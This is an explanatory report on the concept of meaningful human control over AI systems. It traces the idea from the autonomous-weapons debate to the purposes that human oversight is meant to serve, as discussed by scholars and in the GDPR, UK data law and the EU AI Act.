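# Meaningful human control over AI systems: what it is meant to secure and why its purpose is often left unstated

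## What is meaningful human control, and where did the idea come from?

Meaningful human control is the demand that people have real control over the decisions that AI systems make or shape. A British campaign group coined the phrase in 2013, during the debate over autonomous weapons. Engineers, lawyers and philosophers now also apply it to cars, hospitals and government offices. People who call for it may want safety, someone to hold responsible, respect for human dignity, public consent or trust, but they often do not say which. They also disagree about what makes control meaningful.

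It is easier to say what does not count as meaningful human control than what does. In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, a primer from a Washington think tank, Horowitz and Scharre (2015) described a person in a room whose whole job is to press a button whenever a light bulb comes on. Each press fires a weapon. The person fires every shot but knows nothing about the target and decides nothing, so a wire could do the same job.

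According to accounts of the war in Gaza, Israel's Lavender system generated tens of thousands of possible human targets in the opening phase of the war. *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), an analysis from the Lieber Institute, the law-of-war centre at the US military academy, reports that operators often spent about twenty seconds on each target before authorising a strike. If that is right, human approval of each strike added very little.

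### In, on and out of the loop

An automated decision system is software that makes or recommends decisions about people or targets, such as whether to score a traveller as a risk or how to score a loan application. An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Richard Moyes, who runs the group that coined the phrase "meaningful human control", described such weapons more mechanically to the House of Lords Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). He said that a commander puts the weapon into an area, and its sensors then determine exactly where and when it applies force by matching what they detect to a stored target profile.

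People usually classify such systems by the human's role. With a human in the loop, a person must approve or make each decision before it takes effect. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. With the human out of the loop, the system acts without anyone approving its decisions or supervising it. The US military's categories for weapons follow this pattern, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains, and they depend on the operator's role rather than on how sophisticated the machine is. A "fire and forget" missile that steers itself after launch still counts as having a human in the loop, because a person picked the target. Human oversight, the usual term in European law, means that assigned people monitor an AI system in use and intervene when needed.

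All of these terms describe a person's position relative to the system, but they don't specify how much that person understands or can change. The supervisor of a missile-defence battery, who is only on the loop, may have far more control over what happens than the button-presser, who is in it.

### A pledge in the House of Lords

On 26 March 2013 a peer asked the British government for its policy on autonomous weapons. Lord Astor of Hever, a junior defence minister, promised that the operation of weapons systems "will always—always—be under human control" (Hansard, *Armed Forces*, 2013). Minutes earlier he had told the House that some naval defensive systems could run in automatic mode, with personnel setting the parameters. So the promise evidently covered machines that fire without anyone approving the shot.

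Article 36, a non-governmental organisation named after the treaty article on reviewing new weapons, replied within weeks. Its paper *Killer Robots* (2013) welcomed the pledge, which by implication ruled out fully autonomous weapons for good, but argued that the government had to spell out what "human control" meant. The paper pointed out that a human would set some of the mission parameters even for a fully autonomous weapon, and that this alone is not enough control. A 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note also cast doubt on the pledge. It said that letting an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors, without consulting a human, would be "only a small technical step", and would be "entirely legal" provided that the controlling system properly assessed the principles of the law of war.

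Hence the adjective. Article 36 asked the government to commit to *meaningful* human control over individual attacks, and listed what that would take at a minimum:

- **Information.** The operator and the attack's planners need to know the target area, why the system has proposed a given object as a target, what the mission is for, and what the weapon will do there, at once and in the longer term.
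- **Action.** A human operator must do something positive to start the attack. A weapon that fires unless somebody objects would fail.
- **Accountability.** The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must answer for its outcome. (This is responsibility, in the sense of being the person who may rightly take the blame. Accountability can also mean something different, the ability to find out and demand the reasons for a decision.)

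The person in the room with the light bulb meets the action requirement but not the information requirement. This lack of information also makes it doubtful that the person could fairly answer for the outcome, which suggests that the information requirement matters most.

Lord Astor later gave the Lords a fuller account of British practice, which Article 36's *UK "mindful of and working to define" meaningful human control* reproduces. In British operations, he wrote, a human assessed every target and authorised every release of weapons. The button-presser authorises the release without being able to assess the target, and the group had asked how much assessment is enough.

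### Why "individual attacks"?

Article 36 asked for human control over each attack, rather than over weapons or wars, because of how the law of war works. The law's proportionality rule forbids an attack whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. No formula determines when harm becomes excessive, so somebody has to weigh two unlike things and decide. Article 36 held that this is a moral judgment, not a calculation that a good enough computer might one day complete. The ministry had called proportionality a problem "difficult for a machine to solve", and the group objected even to that wording because it implied that a solution exists.

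The group also made a less familiar argument, that the rules keep their force because people who could break them repeatedly choose to comply. Choosing to comply has value only if one could do otherwise, and hardly anyone would want to field a machine that is free to commit war crimes. If machines took over the judgments, then, the law would no longer be built on human moral decisions, however well the machines performed.

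The argument that the law needs human judgment does not depend on any forecast about what AI will fail to do, which is a strength because such forecasts have aged badly. But it does not by itself show that an autonomous weapon is unacceptable, since a commander who sends one out has also made a moral judgment, about the launch. To reach that conclusion, one has to say how much killing a single judgment may cover. The phrase "individual attacks" sets the limit at one attack.

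In a 2016 background paper for treaty delegates, Moyes of Article 36 warned that if commanders could apply their legal judgment to a whole campaign at once, they might find it lawful on its broad expected results even though it contained many actions that were violations in themselves. Autonomy adds to this risk because when a machine searches for and strikes targets over a wide area for a long time, armies may be tempted to treat the entire operation as one attack. National reviews of new weapons would be a poor defence, since reviewers would be applying a test that the weapons themselves were loosening.

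The weakness is that nobody has fixed the size of an attack. An attack can involve several strikes on several objects. It remains partly open how close together these must be and how long the attack may last, as Moyes and the political scientist Heather Roff acknowledged in a paper of the same month.

### Control over what?

By May 2014, when states first met in Geneva to discuss autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, delegates were using "meaningful human control" without its qualifier, "over individual attacks". *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, highlighted the omission with a heading that ended in a blank: "Meaningful Human Control over ______?" It identified at least three ways to fill the blank: the weapon system, its critical functions, or each attack. "Critical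 functions" is the International Committee of the Red Cross's term for acquiring, tracking, selecting and attacking targets.

The choice matters in practice, for example with the automatic guns and interceptors that defend ships and bases against incoming missiles. At least 30 countries had them by 2015, by Horowitz and Scharre's count. Humans set the rules of engagement, switch the system on, watch it and can switch it off, but they do not approve each shot. If humans must control the weapon, these systems easily meet the requirement. If humans must control the critical functions, the systems seem to fail, because the machine selects the targets and fires. If humans must control the attack, the answer depends on whether a salvo of incoming missiles counts as one attack or twenty. Moyes himself told the Lords committee in 2023 that missile defence of this kind operates "in an effectively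 controlled manner".

Campaigners did not use the phrase consistently either. *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), a memorandum by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic (IHRC), ties the phrase to the critical functions and, a few lines later, calls for control over individual attacks. This looseness may have helped the phrase spread. By the memorandum's count, at least nine states mentioned human control at the 2014 meeting, and at least 27 did a year later.

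UNIDIR preferred "meaningful human control" to talk of humans in or on "the loop", because the new phrase draws attention to the quality of control and implies that a human answers for each attack. It also doubted that the phrase needed a precise definition, since treaties already rely on undefined terms such as "unnecessary suffering". The comparison is not quite fair, because "unnecessary suffering" names the evil that the rule exists to prevent, which gives a court or an army lawyer something to work from, while "meaningful human control" names an arrangement but not its purpose.

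### Filling the phrase in

Horowitz and Scharre worried that "meaningful human control" would become a pleasant-sounding catchphrase if left undefined, so they looked at how soldiers already use weapons to define it. A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range acts entirely on what sensors and processors report, and a computer then guides the missile. The person in the room also acts on a machine's signal, so a usable definition has to distinguish the two cases. For Horowitz and Scharre, the difference is that the pilot combines the signal with knowledge of the weapon, the possible targets and the situation to judge whether the shot is lawful.

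Horowitz and Scharre identified three components of meaningful human control: operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon; they have enough information to ensure that their actions are lawful; and the weapon has been properly designed and tested, and its users trained to know its limits. By this standard, they considered stricter proposals too demanding. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of scholars, had wanted commanders to have "full contextual and situational awareness" and a means to call off an attack quickly. Horowitz and Scharre objected that no one has had full awareness of a distant target since the catapult, and that even a thrown rock cannot be recalled.

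That is a good objection to those two demands, but the method behind it draws a definition from current practice, and such a definition will tend to approve that practice. Supervised air defence is among the paper's cases of meaningful control. Yet the paper's real-world example of a failure for which no human might be responsible is the American Patriot air-defence system, which shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, early in the Iraq war, and killed the pilots.

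Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, started from two premises that they expected most people to share. The first is that a machine applying force with no human control at all is unacceptable. The second is that a human who presses "fire" on a computer's cue, without "cognitive clarity or awareness", is not exercising control. They then set out four elements of meaningful human control. The technology should be predictable, reliable and transparent. The user should have accurate information about the outcome sought, the technology and the context. A human should act in time and have some chance to intervene in time afterwards. There should also be accountability "to a certain standard".

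Roff and Moyes spread human control over the period before a conflict (design, purchase, and training), the attack itself, and accountability afterwards. They insist that control over attacks must sit at the tactical level and that orders from a distant headquarters cannot replace it. They are more flexible about other elements. "Timely" can mean anything from picoseconds to days, and another system may intervene instead of a person. They regard how much of each element is enough as a political choice, and in their account the word "meaningful" mainly signals that this choice still has to be made.

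States disagree about the wording. The Lieber Institute reports that more than 70 of them backed a binding standard of human control or judgment in Geneva in March 2026, while the United States rejected the phrase "human control" altogether. Some researchers would also drop the phrase. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) proposes "command" instead, arguing that it is paradoxical to acquire autonomous systems and then supervise them closely.

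### Three words, many readings

The law of war had set rough limits on what "meaningful human control" could mean, but those limits no longer applied once people used the phrase outside the military. In 2023 the philosopher Scott Robbins examined the phrase word by word to see how many meanings it could have.

"Meaningful" may describe the human. Someone with no medical training is the wrong person to supervise software that reads X-rays, whatever controls they have. It may describe the control, as it does in most of the literature. Tesla requires drivers who use its Autopilot to stay fully attentive and ready to take over, but drivers need about 8 to 15 seconds after a warning to understand what is happening around them, and a crash can happen in one second. Or it may refer to the things that matter in life, such as what counts as good art or a good job candidate, which people might want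 to keep deciding for themselves.

"Human" is just as open to interpretation. The most obvious human is the operator, but designers choose what to build and which data to use, governments can forbid a use, and the people affected by the system also have a stake. For example, a cyclist can make eye contact with a driver before crossing in front of a car, but loses that small amount of control if the car has no driver. On one reading, no particular human needs to be involved, because a machine that reliably responds to human moral reasons, a condition that philosophers call tracking, would exercise a human *kind* of control.

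"Control" may refer to control over a system's outputs, its inputs, its training data, the settings in which people may use it, or, most broadly, people's say over what a good life is. Control over the training data can matter more than final approval of an output. One program for detecting skin cancer learned from 2,436 images with a recorded skin colour, of which ten showed darker skin. A doctor who is in the loop but does not know this will trust the program's results even when they are unreliable.

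The weapons debate had mostly settled on one combination of these, an operator with a meaningful degree of control over outputs. Robbins's catalogue includes many others but does not rank them. Ranking them would be hard without first saying what the control is supposed to achieve.

### From weapons to cars, clinics and offices

The number of combinations grows as the idea spreads. Writers on self-driving cars and surgical robots took it up, and *Human-controllable AI* (2025) adds medical diagnosis and judicial assistance, presenting the weapons debate as a useful reference for all of them. Some of the content carries over well. Article 36's requirement that the operator know why the system has singled out a particular object needs little rewording for a doctor or a judge.

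Outside weapons law, it is harder to identify what a person should control. Lawyers could use the "attack" as the unit, although its boundaries are unclear. A self-driving car continuously makes small adjustments, and there is no obvious one for a person to approve. A public office makes separate decisions, each with a file and a name, and often has days to consider them, so a human in the loop should be easier to arrange there than anywhere else.

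Human control can still be very limited in practice. The United States revoked the architect Eyal Weizman's permission to travel there without a visa after an algorithm flagged him as a security threat. The official who dealt with him did not know why the algorithm had flagged him, and said that Weizman would have to hand over fifteen years of detailed travel history for anyone to find out whether the flag was right.

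## Why is its purpose so often left unstated?

Most of the dispute over meaningful human control concerns who should exercise it and at what point. A philosopher at the University of Iowa thinks that this starts in the wrong place. Davidovic (2023), in *On the purpose of meaningful human control of AI*, granted the familiar worries, for instance that scholars cannot agree on what such control is and that people tend to trust machines over their own judgment. But she held that another problem comes first: people who call for human control seldom say what they want it for. Her argument goes roughly like this:

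1. Human control can serve different ends.
2. Different ends need different arrangements.
3. People who debate human control mostly discuss who should exercise it and when, and seldom ask why.
4. So the purpose is the first thing to settle, before anyone decides whether to require human control or what form it should take.

The conclusion depends on the first two premises. The third explains why the argument was needed, and it has the least support, because Davidovic cites only two works for it, both about weapons.

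She lists five purposes:

- **Safety and precision.** A person stops a drone strike because the "rocket launcher" that the software detected is a rolled-up carpet.
- **Responsibility and accountability.** When a partly autonomous weapon kills the wrong people, it is clear whether its developers, its buyers or the unit that deployed it must answer for the deaths.
- **Morality and dignity.** A person, and not only a program, makes an end-of-life decision about a patient.
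- **Democratic engagement and consent.** A prisoner understands enough about a risk score to challenge it when seeking parole.
- **Institutional stability.** A self-driving car keeps a human backup who makes no statistical difference to safety, because pedestrians trust the car more that way.

The second item combines accountability and responsibility, which Davidovic herself separates. Accountability sometimes requires only knowing why a decision came out one way rather than another, and software that estimates which factors drove an output may be enough for that. Responsibility requires a person, because nobody can yet hold a machine responsible in any meaningful sense.

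Her best support for the second premise is a contrast between legal responsibility and dignity. Under a strict liability rule, a weapon's owner could count as "in control" and pay for its malfunctions without ever touching it. That would secure legal responsibility but not dignity, which on most accounts requires a human to be the last link in the chain that leads to someone's death.

### Nine jobs for one person

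Three American law professors, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), reached a similar conclusion the same year by studying law rather than philosophy. *Humans in the Loop* examines rules that put people into automated decisions, or keep them out, in fields such as medicine, transport and war. It finds that even policymakers who mean to include a human "rarely articulate what role they want that human to play". This is better evidence than two citations that the purpose goes unstated, although the paper discusses selected laws and does not count how many state a purpose. The two works seem to have reached the point separately, but both draw on a 2019 article by Kiel Brennan-Marquez, Karen Levy and Daniel Susser about people who appear to take part in automated decisions but have no power over them.

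When the purpose of human control is left unstated, nobody can tell whether the human is doing a good job. Michigan's unemployment agency used a program called MIDAS to accuse people of fraud and seize their wages and tax refunds, with no human involved. A later audit found that 93% of these accusations were wrong, compared with 44% where a human had reviewed the case. If the reviewers were there to correct errors, they cut the error rate by about half but still left it far too high. The error rates don't show whether the reviewers succeeded if their job was to give people reasons.

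Crootof and colleagues describe nine roles that a human in the loop might play, but don't claim the list is complete. The table lists these roles beside the five purposes.

| Role | What the human is there to do | Nearest of the five purposes |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix errors, fit the decision to the case, counter bias | Safety and precision |
| Resilience | Take over or shut the system down when it fails | None listed; closest to safety |
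| Justificatory | Give reasons that people can accept or contest | Accountability; democratic engagement and consent |
| Dignitary | Protect the dignity of the people affected | Morality and dignity |
| Accountability | Bear liability or blame | Responsibility |
| Stand-in | Show that somebody has done something about the risk | Institutional stability, loosely |
| Friction | Slow the system down | None |
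| "Warm body" | Keep a human job in existence | None |
| Interface | Help users deal with the system | None |

Crootof and colleagues use "accountability" for taking the blame, and they put the giving of reasons under justification.

Resilience could go under safety, but it requires different skills. Spotting a bad recommendation takes knowledge of the case, while landing a plane after the autopilot fails takes practice at flying by hand. Friction has no counterpart among the five purposes. A regulator might require human approval of each high-frequency trade simply to slow trading down. The "warm body" role is unusual because it benefits the person in the loop rather than the people the decisions affect. Keeping doctors in their jobs this way may be good for doctors, but not for patients if the doctors make more mistakes than the software would.

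The nine roles also don't give the public a say in whether to use a system at all, because Crootof and colleagues count someone as a human in the loop only if that person is an individual involved in a particular decision. They chose this definition because they think lawmakers usually have such a person in mind. Davidovic thinks the people on whom an institution uses an algorithm can also exercise control over it.

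### The MABA-MABA trap

Engineers have long divided work between people and automation using lists headed "men are better at" and "machines are better at", or "MABA-MABA" for short. Machines are fast, consistent and cheap to copy, but they can fail when a situation differs even slightly from those they were built for. People handle odd cases better, but they are slow and inconsistent, and they get tired. A policymaker who reads such a list may conclude that adding a person to the machine will give the best of both. Crootof and colleagues call this conclusion a trap, because a person and a machine working together have problems that neither has alone.

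In cars, for example, software is good at following the curves of a highway and bad at dealing with strange debris, so going by the list, the driver should take control when debris appears. But US regulators found sixteen crashes in which Tesla's Autopilot had switched itself off less than one second before impact. A person may well be better than software at judging debris, but not when they have less than a second to do it.

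Sometimes the fault lies almost entirely in the connection between the operators and the system. In 2017 the destroyer USS John McCain collided with another vessel, and ten sailors died. The captain had switched an error-prone navigation system to manual mode. He did not know that this removed several safeguards and let the helmsmen transfer steering between stations without realising it. A notice showed which station was steering, but the type was so small that neither helmsman saw it was the wrong one.

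The trap also makes the question of purpose easier to overlook, because a list of what people do better than machines seems to answer it. That answer assumes that the aim is better performance. But a judge who has to look a defendant in the eye and explain a sentence may be worth having even if software matches the judge at every measurable task.

### Explanations for the silence

The best-documented explanation, at least in the weapons debate, is that campaigners and diplomats kept the phrase "meaningful human control" vague on purpose. Roff and Moyes acknowledged in 2016 that the details had stayed open "so as to foster conversation and agreement". Article 36 recommended human control as a starting point partly because it was open to parties who expected different things from autonomous weapons. The University of Pennsylvania's Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law reports that Moyes privately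 called the phrase a "political concept" for getting states to the negotiating table, but this is a second-hand account.

*A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"* (Crootof, 2016) defended the vagueness of the phrase "meaningful human control". One state might take it to require human approval of every action, another a power of veto, and a third nothing beyond the original programming, yet all three can sign an agreement and work out the details later. States accepted a right to life in the same way while disagreeing about abortion and capital punishment. Vague rules can also rule out the extremes. States still argue about whether the law of war's ban on weapons that are indiscriminate by nature covers landmines that disable themselves, but they agree that it prohibits some weapons.

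Crootof's three imaginary states, however, disagree about what control requires, not about what it is for. The same vagueness probably accommodates both kinds of disagreement, since one government could sign to reduce civilian deaths and another to have someone to prosecute. But the documents show only that the advocates left the content open. The explanation also explains little about why a benefits office or a road-safety agency would leave the purpose unstated, since neither has rival states to reconcile. Even among states, the vagueness has not persuaded everyone. Project Ploughshares' *Meaningful human control and AI-enabled warfare* reports that several influential countries, the United States in particular, fear that the phrase could invite scrutiny of their existing military systems.

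There is good evidence that in some cases the purpose is unstated because nobody chose to have a human there for any particular reason. Crootof and colleagues found that law often puts people into the loop by accident. In the United States, companies that make decision software for doctors can avoid expensive regulatory review by keeping a doctor in the loop. Liability rules were not written to guide the design of cars, but they may give carmakers a reason to hand control to the driver just before a crash, because the driver is then more likely to be blamed.

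The other explanations are more conjectural. One is that a person in the loop may look like the obvious remedy. Crootof and colleagues point out that such a person is concrete and easy to identify, and therefore a familiar target of regulation. They infer this from the rules themselves, and write only that regulators "likely believe" they can combine the best of humans and machines.

The purpose may also go unstated because the phrase "human in the loop" covers several different jobs. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the phrase to three traditions. In aviation the human prevents unintended harm, in weapons the human authorises serious actions, and in machine learning the human's responses help to train the model. The phrase does mix these jobs, but it is a guess that this causes people to leave the purpose out. The guess is reasonable, because a writer who adopts the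 phrase inherits all three jobs and may not notice that there is a choice to make.

Finally, some purposes are awkward to admit. Professionals who want human control in order to keep their jobs have good reason to justify it as a way to catch errors, and a company that wants its drivers to take the blame for crashes is unlikely to say so. Crootof and colleagues suspect that both happen but cannot show how often.

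The same awkwardness affects the fifth of Davidovic's purposes, which is to reassure the public. If a human is there only for that reason, an institution that states this purpose, as she demands, would end the reassurance. This seems to be more an objection to the purpose than to her demand. She leaves open whether reassurance is a good reason for human control, and says only that where it is the reason, it should shape the design.

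### When vagueness stops being useful

Rebecca Crootof wrote the 2016 defence of vagueness and co-wrote the 2023 complaint that policymakers don't say what the human is for. The two positions are compatible. States can agree on a principle and let practice define it over decades, but a regulator writing a rule for automated trucks doesn't have that long, because somebody has to build the truck, train the driver and decide afterwards whether the arrangement worked.

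Even in 2016, Crootof limited what "meaningful human control" could mean. She proposed an "interpretive floor", under which no reading of the phrase may weaken the law's existing protections. These require attackers to distinguish civilians from lawful targets, avoid excessive harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. For example, a commander who can use either a precision-guided missile or a bomber with a human pilot should not have to choose the bomber for the sake of more control if the missile would put fewer people at risk.

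This already partly answers the question of purpose. The floor suits people who value control because it protects soldiers and civilians. Someone who thinks it is wrong in itself for a machine to decide to kill a person might accept some extra risk to prevent that, and would then have to reject the floor. A post on the legal forum Just Security left open whether human control matters only because it helps armies obey existing law or is a separate requirement. A vague treaty can leave that question unanswered, but setting a limit on how to interpret the treaty requires an answer.

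### Authors who did state a purpose

Davidovic's third premise is too strong as a description of everything written on the subject. Human Rights Watch and IHRC stated in 2016 that requiring human control would protect the dignity of human life, help armies comply with the law and promote accountability for unlawful acts. Amoroso, an international lawyer, and Tamburrini, a philosopher of science, used the three main arguments against autonomous weapons to work out what human control has to achieve (2019). *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (2021) develops their idea and gives the human three roles.

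The first is the **fail-safe actor**. Image-recognition systems have mistaken school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles, errors a person would be unlikely to make. So even if a weapon made fewer mistakes than soldiers on average, a person might still prevent some of its worst ones. The model for this role is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who correctly judged that a satellite warning of American missiles was a false alarm.

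The human must also be an **accountability attractor**, which this report treats as a matter of responsibility. A conviction for a war crime requires intent or knowledge, and a commander who could not have foreseen what a weapon would do may have had neither. Control must therefore be tight enough for a court to blame someone fairly. Amoroso and Tamburrini reject making the state pay for all damage instead, because compensation does not condemn anyone for a crime.

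In the argument from dignity, the human acts as a "moral agency enactor", ensuring that someone capable of moral choice makes the decisions about people's lives, bodies and property in war.

These three roles were set out years before Davidovic's article and cover the first three of her purposes. The other two, public consent and trust in institutions, apply less on a battlefield, where the people targeted are not asked for their consent.

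More recent work on human oversight also tends to state a purpose, usually safety, but only briefly. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which came out of a multidisciplinary seminar, treats oversight as "a control and safety layer" within a larger system for managing risk. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) says in one sentence that the aim is to mitigate risks, then turns to the stages and organisational levels at which oversight can happen. It would therefore be fairer to complain that people who name a purpose often do not use it to decide anything. Human Rights Watch and IHRC, for instance, expected one requirement to deliver three different goods.

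### Can one arrangement serve several purposes?

Davidovic accepts that a single call for human control may have more than one purpose behind it. Amoroso and Tamburrini go further and insist that human control over weapons must fulfil all three of their roles "jointly and invariably". They propose to manage this by varying the amount of control:

- **By default,** a human chooses the target, either alone or from options that a program suggests.
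- **By international agreement,** a program may select targets for a human to approve. This might suit targets that humans have already chosen at the planning stage, or a desert or stretch of open sea with no civilians.
- **For purely defensive systems that attack objects,** such as incoming missiles, a human may supervise and keep a veto.
- **A weapon that selects and attacks targets with no further human involvement** does not qualify, unless its area and running time are so limited that the choice of target is really the operator's.

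In missile defence, all three roles are compatible with fairly light human control. No person is the target, so dignity requires very little. A supervisor with a veto can deal with some malfunctions, and it is clear who was in charge. Unlike Davidovic's approach, which varies the arrangement with the purpose, this one keeps the purposes fixed and varies the arrangement with what the weapon attacks, where it operates and how predictable it is.

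The fail-safe role is the weak point, because the argument for it covers the mistakes a human would catch but not those a human would add. A person who can call off an attack on a school bus can also overrule the machine when it is right. Amoroso and Tamburrini themselves warn that a veto may not be much use either, because people trust a machine too much when overriding it is their only job. If human involvement caused more civilian deaths in some setting, the fail-safe role would be a reason to reduce it there, but the moral agency role would still require it, so no arrangement could fully satisfy both.

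Crootof and colleagues face this kind of conflict more openly. They think that even if an algorithm could predict reoffending better than any judge, which they regard as a very big "if", there might still be good reason to keep the judge at the centre of sentencing, for the sake of dignity and of giving reasons. Stating the purposes makes clear what one would be giving up, but not how much accuracy it is worth sacrificing for a human decision.

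### Are the five purposes of the same kind?

If human control is only a means to safety, it can be replaced. Davidovic says that the human's place in the process should depend on "whatever works more effectively", so if a machine does better alone, there is no safety reason to keep the human. The same is true of accountability where software can supply the reasons for a decision.

If respecting a person's dignity requires a human decision, no improvement in the software can meet that requirement. Democratic engagement is similar, because having a say is part of what makes a procedure fair, whether or not it leads to better decisions.

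Responsibility is harder to classify. It requires a human, but Davidovic allows that even an arbitrary assignment of control might be enough, as long as it is clear. It is doubtful that a person chosen this way controls anything. An owner who pays under a strict liability rule, for example, may have had no way to prevent the harm, so the rule ensures that someone pays without ensuring much control.

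Institutional stability may not belong on the list. Davidovic describes it as a case where the benefit can lie only in the appearance of control. Meaningful control is supposed to be more than nominal, but nominal control, like that of the person in the room with the light bulb, would serve this purpose for as long as the public believed in it.

Because of these differences, asking her question of why one wants a human may show that no human is needed, as well as inform how human control is designed. If trials show that software does better alone at finding tumours, a hospital that wants fewer missed tumours should be willing to take the doctor out of the loop, but a hospital that thinks patients are owed a human decision should not.

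## What do laws and military rules say human control is for?

Binding rules ought to be clearer about purpose than campaigns or academic debates, because the officials and judges who apply a rule rarely helped draft it. The main texts do state purposes more often than Davidovic's complaint would suggest, but some of these purposes are too broad to give much guidance, and others appear in non-binding documents.

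### The GDPR and the "token gesture"

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them to a similar degree. Typical cases are loan or job applications that software rejects without anyone looking at them. The right has exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions that a statute authorises. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

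A human can therefore take part in making the decision, which keeps it outside Article 22, or hear the affected person's complaint afterwards. Hearing the complaint clearly serves contestation, the person's ability to challenge a decision and have it reconsidered. The purpose of having a human take part in the decision itself is less clear. The article mentions only the person's "rights and freedoms and legitimate interests". The accompanying recital mentions errors and discrimination, but the remedy it proposes is sound statistics and technical safeguards.

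The European Commission had explained the rule's predecessor more fully. In 1990 it said that people have an interest in taking part in decisions that matter to them, and that institutions should not judge them on a "data shadow" alone. In 1992 it added that a decision-maker may give too much weight to a machine's seemingly objective result. This is an early description of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when one should question it. The concern fits the rule badly, because the rule applies only when no human takes part and so does nothing about an official who takes part but accepts the machine's output without question.

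The EU's data protection authorities addressed this problem in guidelines adopted in 2017 and revised in 2018. They wrote that human involvement must be meaningful, not just a "token gesture". The person needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. If staff routinely apply a machine's profile without any real influence on the result, the decision still counts as solely automated. These criteria cover what the reviewer must be able to do, but not why. A reviewer who checks for errors and never speaks to the applicant could satisfy them, and so could one who hears the applicant out.

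In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice extended Article 22 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring agency. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a SCHUFA score. When the applicant asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, it gave only a general outline, citing trade secrecy, and argued that the lender had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise there would be a gap in people's protection, because the lender could not explain the score and SCHUFA, which could, would not be responsible for the decision.

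That reasoning is mostly about accountability, because it depends on who can explain the score. The ruling leaves open how much thought a loan officer must add before the lender is no longer drawing strongly on the score.

Oddly, a lender whose staff do think about each score owes applicants none of Article 22's safeguards, although the rest of the GDPR still applies. This makes sense if the safeguards are meant to catch errors, which a thoughtful loan officer may already do, but not if they are meant to let applicants argue their case and the officer never hears from them.

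### "Meaningful human involvement" in British law

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU, then replaced its version of Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the new wording, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision is based on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour.

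The Act is also more permissive than the old rule. Organisations may now leave most significant decisions to software, as long as they inform the people affected, let them make representations, and give them access to human intervention and a way to contest the result. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as information about health or religion. In effect, human involvement now comes after the decision instead of before it, which suits people who want human control so that decisions can be contested, but is a loss for people who think software should not make such decisions at all.

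The Act does not define "meaningful", but it lets a minister make regulations declaring that particular kinds of case do, or do not, have meaningful human involvement. A minister could presumably use such regulations to decide whether a quick look at a file is enough. Parliament would have little to judge them by, since the only stated purpose is again to safeguard people's rights, freedoms and legitimate interests.

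### The AI Act states an aim

The EU's AI Act of 2024 covers far more than decisions without a human. Its rules on human oversight apply to "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and to AI inside products such as medical devices. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to this task must be able to:

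- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override its output;
- halt it safely with a stop button or something similar.

The requirement is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The Act's recitals justify this by citing the serious consequences of a wrong match. Yet EU or national law may waive the second check as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a wrong match can deprive someone of their liberty.

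The EU has delayed these duties. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law, reportedly moved the start from August 2026 to December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as recruitment software, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. It did not amend the oversight article itself, and the European Commission's *Article 14* page, which gives the consolidated text as of July 2026, shows no changes to it.

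Under Article 14(2) of the EU AI Act, human oversight "shall aim to prevent or minimise the risks to health ...", particularly those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. So one of the most important AI laws in force does state a purpose for oversight. That purpose also affects what the Act requires, because oversight measures must be in proportion to the risks, the system's autonomy and the context.

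It does less to weaken Davidovic's broader argument that the purpose should determine the design. "Health" and "safety" are specific enough for an engineer to use, but "fundamental rights" is not, because the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights covers dignity, non-discrimination, privacy, good administration, a fair trial and much else. Someone who wants an overseer to catch errors can appeal to the article, and so can someone who thinks people are owed a human decision. But nearly all the abilities it lists serve to catch errors. An overseer could have all of them without ever hearing from the person affected or giving that person a reason. Article 86 of the Act separately gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions.

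The stated aim also doesn't determine whether a system needs human oversight. Article 14 requires oversight for every high-risk system and lets only its form and extent vary. If an overseer made a system less safe, the article would still require oversight, even though this would conflict with its stated aim.

Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together?*, asked how far the Act's oversight rules serve fairness, a word that it uses five times in 144 pages and never defines in its binding part. From the wider literature they drew three aims for oversight:

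- **Correcting bias and error.** Police officers review an AI system's analysis of airline passengers before deciding whom to investigate further.
- **Having someone to hold liable.** An AI system has no legal personality, so a doctor who confirms its diagnosis can answer for a mistake. Corrêa and colleagues call this accountability, but it is closer to responsibility.
- **Empathy.** A teacher who talks to a failing student may learn about an undiagnosed learning disability or younger siblings at home, and adjust the assessment.

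They concluded that the Act only partly carries out these aims. They criticised how it divides oversight duties between the companies that build systems and the organisations that use them. It also lacks provisions on oversight by whole organisations and on how long oversight must last. Its transparency measures may encourage people to rely on the system too much.

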